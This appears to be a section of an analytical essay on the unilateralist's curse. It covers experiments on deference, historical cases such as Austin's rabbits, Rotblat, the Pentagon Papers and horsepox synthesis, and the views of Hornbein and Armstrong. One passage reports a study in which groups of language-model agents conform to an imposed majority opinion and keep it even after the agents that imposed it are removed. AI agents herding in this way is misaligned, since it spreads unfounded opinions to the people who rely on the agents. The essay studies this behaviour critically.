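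A defender of equal treatment could reply that if people can't find the right weights, a simple rule may be safer than asking them to try. This is reasonable when the gap in accuracy is small. If the partners' errors have standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, an equal average gives an error of 0.90, which is close to the 0.83 that ideal weights would give and better than the stronger member's 1.00. Partners who set their own weights might easily do worse, especially if each thought they were the better judge.

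When one member is much more accurate than the other, letting that member decide alone works better than averaging their judgments equally. If their errors are 0.5 and 2, the equal average has twice the better member's error, while the better member's judgment alone comes very close to the ideal. Deferring is as simple as averaging equally, since nobody has to calculate weights, but somebody has to identify the better judge and the other member has to accept the answer.

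A group could make deference easier by agreeing whose judgment to favor before a decision comes up. A laboratory might agree that the person with the best record on questions of biological risk will decide whether to publish, or that her vote will count for more. Her colleagues then don't have to admit during an argument that her judgment is better than theirs. The experiments with pairs did not test such an arrangement, so it is uncertain whether people would keep to it.

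### Majorities of language-model agents

In a large group, people who give others too much weight may follow a majority that formed by accident. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, using nine large language models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions, such as support for renewable energy or for fossil fuels. In a typical simulation, 50 agents all ran on the same model. At each step, one randomly chosen agent received the others' current opinions and stated its own. The agents had no memory of earlier steps.

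De Marzo and colleagues tested groups of 50 agents running on the model Gemma 3 27B. When the agents began evenly divided between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", they consistently converged on gender self-identification. When 45 of the 50 began with biological sex classification, virtually every group converged on that opinion. Groups running on the same model always converged on renewable energy, however they began, and agents running on Llama 3.1 8B did not get stuck on the gender question. The researchers also measured how strongly each model followed the majority and how strongly it leaned towards one opinion. They estimated that a group could get stuck on the opinion it would otherwise reject for more than 60% of the pairs of opinions with Gemma, 60% with Gemini and 30% with ChatGPT. In one simulation, they added 35 agents that never changed their opinion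 and later removed them. The original 50 kept the opinion that the added agents had imposed.

This experiment tests conformity rather than unilateral action, since no agent could decide for the group. De Marzo and colleagues also inferred each model's leaning from how its agents behaved in groups, so the results don't directly compare an agent's answers in a group with its answers alone. And because many of the questions depend on values, the answers can't be scored for accuracy to show which agents should have deferred. But the simulations show why a visible majority can be poor evidence. The experimenters assigned the 45 agents the same starting opinion, so an agent that joined them learned nothing about which opinion was better. Each agent that joined made the majority look stronger without adding independent evidence, as in an information cascade.

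### From short tasks to dangerous findings

The experiments with people used short tasks to which the experimenters knew the right answers, so they could measure each person's accuracy and work out how much weight each opinion deserved. Nobody can do this for a scientist deciding whether to publish a dangerous finding. Explicit feedback had little effect on how much weight people gave each opinion, even in a simple visual task, but that doesn't show how they would respond to a professional reputation or a long record of public predictions.

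The gaps in ability were also modest. In the first experiment by Bahrami and colleagues, the weaker partner was always more than half as sensitive as the stronger one, and the researchers had to degrade the displays to create larger gaps. A specialist and a novice may differ by far more, and people may find a gap that large easier to accept. People readily defer to a pilot or a surgeon, and most of the uninformed voters in the laboratory elections deferred too. The equality bias may mainly affect colleagues who all have some claim to expertise, such as the members of one laboratory.

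The pairs also had to reach a joint answer, so a participant who underrated his partner still had to persuade her, and her objections gave him another chance to notice that he was wrong. A scientist who underrates his colleagues can publish without speaking to them. The bias could therefore do more harm in a unilateralist situation than in these experiments, though knowing that he alone would be responsible might also make the scientist more careful.

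## Historical cases of unilateral action

Historical decisions had high stakes, unlike the experiments, but they are harder to score because nobody knows what would have happened if the person who acted had held back. It still helps to ask who else could have acted, whether they had the same goals as the person who did, whether they knew less, and how the action turned out.

### Rabbits in Australia

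Bostrom and colleagues treat Thomas Austin's release of rabbits as a fairly clear case of harm from acting alone. Austin, a wealthy settler, imported rabbits from England in 1859 so he could hunt them on his estate in Victoria. In their account, Australia had almost no wild rabbits then, although many people could have introduced them. This makes it sound as if other settlers had considered doing so and decided against it.

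Many people had released rabbits in Australia before Austin did. *The role of quoll (Dasyurus) predation in the outcome of pre-1900 introductions* (Peacock and Abbott, 2013) collects more than 90 earlier records of people importing, selling, moving or releasing rabbits. *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia* (Alves, Carneiro and colleagues, 2022) reports that at least 30% of these records, or about 27, describe releases into the wild. The rabbits usually died out or stayed close to where people had freed them.

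Alves and colleagues compared the DNA of 187 rabbits to find out why Austin's spread. Of the 62 from mainland Australia, 57 belonged to a single group, most closely related to wild rabbits from the part of England where Austin's family lived. Earlier settlers had mostly released domestic rabbits, whereas Austin's were partly wild. One of his relatives recalled that the family sent six wild rabbits and seven from village hutches. 24 arrived, probably because they bred on the voyage. Alves and colleagues think this wild ancestry helped them survive, although farmers also helped by creating pasture and killing predators.

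Asking his neighbours would probably not have stopped Austin. Cooke and Munday describe how the Geelong Advertiser, a local newspaper, praised his shipment but urged him to keep his hares confined in case they became a pest. The hares died of heat stress within a fortnight. If Austin's neighbours shared the newspaper's view, they would have misjudged the rabbits as he did, and a vote would not have corrected the mistake.

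Austin's guess about the odds may even have been reasonable. After 27 harmless releases, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule of thumb, puts the chance that the next one will cause an invasion at 1 in 29, or 3.4%. (The calculations in this section are the author's own.) But the earlier releases were a poor guide to what partly wild rabbits would do, and even a 3.4% chance was serious given the possible damage. The rabbits spread by about 100 kilometres a year. They had reached New South Wales by 1880 and Western Australia by 1894, according to the National Museum of Australia's *Rabbits introduced*, and they still cost the economy more than $200 million a year.

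The number of people able to release rabbits mattered. If each release had a 3.4% chance of causing an invasion, 30 settlers making one release each would have a 65% chance of causing at least one. The unilateralist's curse has similar arithmetic, but here the risk comes from differences between batches of rabbits and would be the same if all 30 settlers held identical opinions.

Austin and other landowners also had different goals. He wanted rabbits for sport, while the others bore much of the cost. *How wild rabbits shaped the wide brown land* (Myrtle, 2017) quotes the novelist Anthony Trollope, who wrote in 1873 that some landowners in Victoria and Tasmania were spending thousands trying to exterminate rabbits.

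### Two decisions about nuclear secrets

In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat realized that splitting uranium atoms released more neutrons than it used, so a chain reaction might produce an enormous explosion. According to Bostrom and colleagues, he decided to tell nobody, and other physicists may have done the same. After war broke out, he feared that Germany would build a bomb, so he told colleagues in Britain about the idea.

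Bostrom and colleagues probably overstate Rotblat's role when they conclude that he triggered the British bomb project on his own. Historians usually trace the project to a 1940 memorandum by two other refugee physicists, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls. A French team led by Frédéric Joliot-Curie had already published its own measurements of the extra neutrons in 1939, although the physicist Leo Szilard had asked for secrecy. The French publication fits the unilateralist's curse better than Rotblat's private conversations do, because one team published what others had wanted to keep secret.

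Rotblat's case shows why expertise in one subject may not justify acting alone. He was right about the physics, but his decision also depended on how close Germany was to a bomb and what the Allies would do with theirs. He later decided he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively, and he left the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme to build it. Suppose a decision is sound only if a physicist is right about three independent questions, and he has a 95% chance of being right about the physics and a 70% chance on each of the other two. His chance of being right about all three is then 47%.

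Rotblat could have been right to act on the risk of a German bomb even though Germany never built one. In 1939 such a bomb was a real possibility, and the consequences would have been terrible if only Germany had one.

Forty years later, staff at the Progressive, an American political magazine, deduced how a hydrogen bomb works and published an article explaining it. They argued that nuclear secrecy let a small elite make policy without public scrutiny, and that ending it was worth the risk of helping countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa to build the weapon. Bostrom and colleagues say that only four governments were thought to know the secret and that each had chosen to keep it, though five countries had tested hydrogen bombs by then.

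Those governments had far more expertise than the magazine, but their silence was weak evidence of whether publication would serve the public. A government with hydrogen bombs has a military reason to stop other countries from getting them, even if its own citizens might gain from an open debate. The magazine's staff could therefore discount the silence without claiming to understand weapons better than the governments did. The staff still had reason to listen to independent physicists who knew how much the article would help a weapons programme.

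The American government obtained a court order against the Progressive's article, but dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information. Even if the Progressive had chosen not to publish, the secret might not have lasted much longer. But anyone with a secret can reason that somebody else will reveal it, and if they all act on that reasoning, the secret will certainly come out.

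It is hard to say what harm followed from the Progressive's article. South Africa built only simpler fission bombs and later dismantled them. India announced a hydrogen bomb test in 1998, but nobody has shown that the article helped. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether Rotblat or the Progressive made the wrong choice.

### Ellsberg and whose view should count

Daniel Ellsberg, a military analyst, leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret official history of American decisions about Vietnam, which newspapers began to publish in 1971. Bostrom and colleagues presume that most other people with access to the papers thought a leak would not serve the common good. If Ellsberg had deferred to an imagined vote among those people, he would have kept the papers secret, and Bostrom and colleagues accept that this seems a bad result.

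Ellsberg had worked on the Pentagon Papers, so he knew much more than the public, but not obviously more than colleagues who had also read them. The risk of prison for leaking the papers gave him a better reason to discount his colleagues' silence. Ellsberg later faced charges that carried a maximum of 115 years. A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* adds that many of those who kept quiet had taken part in the conduct that the papers exposed.

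Suppose 50 other people had read the papers, and they and Ellsberg each judged such questions correctly 75% of the time. Suppose also that each of the 50 had a 98% chance of being kept silent by fear or loyalty, whatever they thought about leaking. By the formula for colleagues with other goals, their silence would reduce Ellsberg's confidence that he should leak the papers only from 75% to 64%. If that chance were only 50%, their silence would be overwhelming evidence against leaking.

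Before he went to the newspapers, Ellsberg also asked several members of Congress to make the papers public, and they declined. Some of them opposed the war as he did, so their refusals should have carried more weight as evidence than his colleagues' silence. But they may have worried mainly about the legal and political risks to themselves.

Bostrom and colleagues (2013) suggest that the principle of conformity might have permitted the leak if the imaginary vote had included people who could not carry it out themselves but might have welcomed it, such as the American public and opponents of the war around the world.

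Ellsberg's colleagues could judge what the Pentagon Papers would reveal, so their honest opinions would have been useful evidence. Most of the public could not, so any claim they had to a vote came mainly from their stake in the decision. The same is true of the Vietnamese, whom the war affected even more.

The principle gives very little protection if an agent can choose the voters after deciding what to do. The Progressive's staff could have imagined a public eager to end nuclear secrecy, while the government could have imagined a public terrified of hydrogen bombs. An agent should decide whose opinions count, and why, before guessing how they would vote. Similarly, a scientist should decide how far to trust her colleagues before she learns which of them agree with her.

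### Horsepox and the recombinant DNA moratorium

A Canadian team led by the virologist David Evans assembled the horsepox virus from pieces of DNA ordered from a company, and published the work in 2018. The researchers hoped it would lead to a better smallpox vaccine. Critics objected that horsepox is a close relative of smallpox, so the same approach might let somebody recreate a disease that vaccination had eradicated.

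The team had the relevant expertise in virology but no comparable advantage in judging whether a terrorist or a government would misuse the method. Other well-equipped laboratories could probably have done the same work. They had not published anything similar, but this didn't show that they thought it too dangerous, since they may have lacked the money or the interest. Two journals reportedly rejected the paper before a third accepted it, but their reasons might have been ordinary scientific ones.

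Scientific journals had already tried to deal with this problem. Bostrom and colleagues describe how a group of journals agreed to screen papers for dangerous information after two studies, one of them the synthesis of poliovirus in 2002, raised fears about biological weapons. Such an agreement weakens if authors can take a rejected paper to another journal, because the most permissive journal then decides whether it is published.

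Nobody is known to have used the horsepox work to cause harm, but this is only weak evidence against a small continuing risk. If the chance of misuse were 1% each year, there would still be a 92% chance of no misuse in the first eight years.

Biologists acted together in an earlier dispute. In 1974 a group of American scientists called for a moratorium on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Any suitably equipped laboratory could have ignored the call, but the moratorium held until February 1975, when scientists met at Asilomar in California and broadly agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

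The most capable researchers held back too. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had helped develop the recombinant DNA technique, both signed the call for a moratorium, even though they were well placed to benefit from carrying on. They could do so without accepting that other people judged the risks better than they did, as long as they agreed that hearing one another's evidence was worth waiting several months.

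The scientists at Asilomar had broadly similar goals, since most wanted the research to continue safely, though many also wanted to be first with a discovery. They could recognize one another's experiments and would probably have noticed if somebody broke the moratorium. The settlers who had rabbits and the officials who had secret papers had none of these advantages. However, nearly all the participants at Asilomar were scientists, so the meeting was better at collecting expert evidence than at giving everybody affected a say.

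No known disaster followed, and regulators later relaxed the rules. The good outcome doesn't show whether the precautions worked, or whether the danger was smaller than scientists had feared and the moratorium delayed useful research for little benefit.

### Which cases bear on capability

| Case | Who else could act | Whether they shared goals | Whether the agent knew more | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
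| Rabbits | Many settlers, some of whom did | Only partly | No | Very harmful |
| Rotblat | Other nuclear physicists | Probably, among Allied physicists | About physics, but not about German progress | Disputed |
| The Progressive | Nuclear-armed governments and other outsiders | Governments had other interests | Less than governments about weapons | Effect on proliferation unknown |
| Pentagon Papers | Others with access | Often not | More than the public, but perhaps not more than colleagues | Widely admired, but effect on the war uncertain |
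| Horsepox | Other well-equipped laboratories | Probably in part | About virology, but not about misuse | No known misuse |
| Recombinant DNA | Other laboratories | Largely | Leading experts held back together | No known disaster |

The cases of Rotblat, the horsepox team and the recombinant DNA researchers are the most informative about capability. Rotblat and the horsepox team were experts on only part of the decision, while the DNA researchers show that even leading experts can find it worthwhile to wait. The Progressive and Ellsberg cases mainly involve differences in goals. Austin had no special ability, and the people around him seem to have known no better than he did.

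A test of whether capable agents should be exempt from this caution would need a case in which an expert shared the others' goals, knew that they had considered and rejected the action, and took it anyway. It would also need a way to learn what would have happened if the expert had held back. None of the six cases comes close to meeting all these conditions.

### The historical objection to the principle

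Bostrom and colleagues admit that people might not have been better off if everyone in the past had followed their principle. Mavericks and dissidents began much of what people now regard as progress, often against strong opposition. In the 2013 version of the paper, they say the principle could seem to have embarrassing implications, such as that Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped arguing that the Earth moves around the Sun.

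They offer several explanations. One is that people may remember successes better than failures. Suppose that only 100 of 1,000 unilateral actions succeed, and that people remember half the successes but only 2% of the failures. They will then remember 50 successes and 18 failures, and might conclude that acting alone usually works. But memory can also distort the record in the other direction. Austin is famous because his rabbits spread, while few people have heard of the settlers whose rabbits did no harm. People who quietly decided against doing something dangerous are even harder to count.

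Another explanation is that the curse offset an opposite tendency. If earlier scholars deferred too much to authority, a little overconfidence may have brought them closer to the right amount of independence. In the earlier model with five agents, the best action threshold was 1.16. If fear of punishment already made each agent demand a signal that strong, adding the same correction for the curse would make the group miss an action with a true value of 1 about 62% of the time, instead of 6%. Bostrom and colleagues suspect that such timidity has faded in science, because scientists now win prizes for originality. If it has not faded, correcting only for the curse could make things worse.

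The 2013 paper also suggests that humanity may have been lucky. A bad policy seems unlikely to keep producing good results for centuries unless all the gambles depended on one question, such as whether science and innovation benefit people on the whole. Suppose that 100 risky projects each have a 40% chance of success. The chance that most of them succeed is less than 2% if they are independent, but 40% if they all succeed or fail together. This explanation is possible, but people could use it to defend almost any advice that history seems to contradict.

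If people were merely lucky, they should follow the principle now, but if the curse was counteracting excessive obedience, they need to know whether that obedience has gone away before following it.

### Hornbein's case for unilateral action

David Hornbein's *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* treats the historical concession as evidence against the principle. Hornbein thinks the forces that discouraged dissent in the past still operate. People copy one another and stay loyal to their group, institutions punish dissenters, and, above all, better ways of doing things are hard to find. A general rule in favour of conformity would add another obstacle. In a field such as weapons technology, he thinks people already understand the dangers and altruists acting alone are a minor part of the problem. He would rather hear arguments about specific harms than a general warning against acting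 alone.

Rotblat and the staff of *The Progressive*, among others, made disputed decisions about dangerous technology while at least claiming to serve the public good. They knew there were dangers, but that did not settle whether the benefits outweighed them.

Hornbein's historical examples also vary in how much they count against the principle. Harriet Tubman led people out of slavery and Oskar Schindler protected Jews from the Nazis. Their opponents did not share their goals, so these cases are weak evidence about when to override the judgment of people who do. Ignaz Semmelweis is a better example. Other doctors also wanted their patients to live, but many rejected his view that doctors' hands were carrying disease to women in childbirth. After he made doctors in a Vienna clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution in 1847, deaths fell sharply. But he could test his idea in one clinic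 and show others the results, which nobody can do with the release of a dangerous secret.

Stanislav Petrov may be Hornbein's best example. In 1983 Petrov, a Soviet officer, received a computer warning of an American missile attack and reported it as a false alarm. He knew the warning system well and doubted that the United States would begin a war with so few missiles. He had something like a veto, because he could stop the warning from going further. If several officers in a chain could each do this, then under the principle of conformity each should be more willing to pass a warning on, but Petrov's knowledge of the system gave him a good reason not to pass this one on.

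A commenter on Hornbein's post replies that Galileo and Ellsberg don't count against the principle, because the people who disagreed with them were not pursuing the same common good. This is more convincing for Ellsberg than for Galileo. The Church had different values from Galileo's modern admirers, but it also disagreed with him about a factual question, on which he had evidence from his telescope.

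In another reply, the commenter argues that technology has changed. If the inventor of the machine gun had held back, somebody else would have invented it a little later, but a single invention might now determine whether civilization survives. Other readers answer that every age has feared its own inventions, and that none has yet led to disaster for humanity as a whole. But people can only look back on history from a world that survived. Long survival is some evidence that the risks were low, but weak evidence about new technologies that can do more damage than the old ones.

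### Where institutions already provide restraint

Armstrong accepts the theory but thinks societies already manage the problem in many situations. Countries that disagree about pollution, for example, usually spend years negotiating and sharing information. Markets even benefit from people who ignore the majority. Most entrepreneurs with an unpopular idea will fail, so each of them has good reason to be cautious, as the curse implies, but society gains from the few who succeed.

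Armstrong thinks the warning matters most for tail risks (small chances of extreme harm), poorly regulated areas and new technologies. Societies prepare badly for disasters that almost never happen. When critics challenged experiments that could make flu viruses more dangerous, the researchers relied on internal reviews and on reviewers with similar priorities. Armstrong sees no reason to expect these ordinary safeguards to work well for a possible pandemic.

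Armstrong's example of weak regulation is lead in gasoline. Governments in the 1920s were not equipped to control pollution, so he argues that the product's designer should have taken more care. But the companies also stood to profit, and better reasoning about the curse would not have removed that motive. Governments seldom regulate new technologies in advance. Armstrong thinks that future AI belongs in all three categories.

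Austin's release of rabbits fits Armstrong's account well, since nobody was responsible for stopping him and the harm soon became impossible to undo. At Asilomar, scientists created rules where few existed. The Progressive case is harder for Armstrong's account to explain, because a powerful institution did intervene, and the intervention failed once enough other people could reveal the secret.

Armstrong's exceptions depend on the situation rather than the agent's ability. He adds that theory matters most where past experience is least useful. An expert's track record is also least informative there, so she has the weakest grounds for exempting herself from caution in the situations where a mistake could do the most harm.
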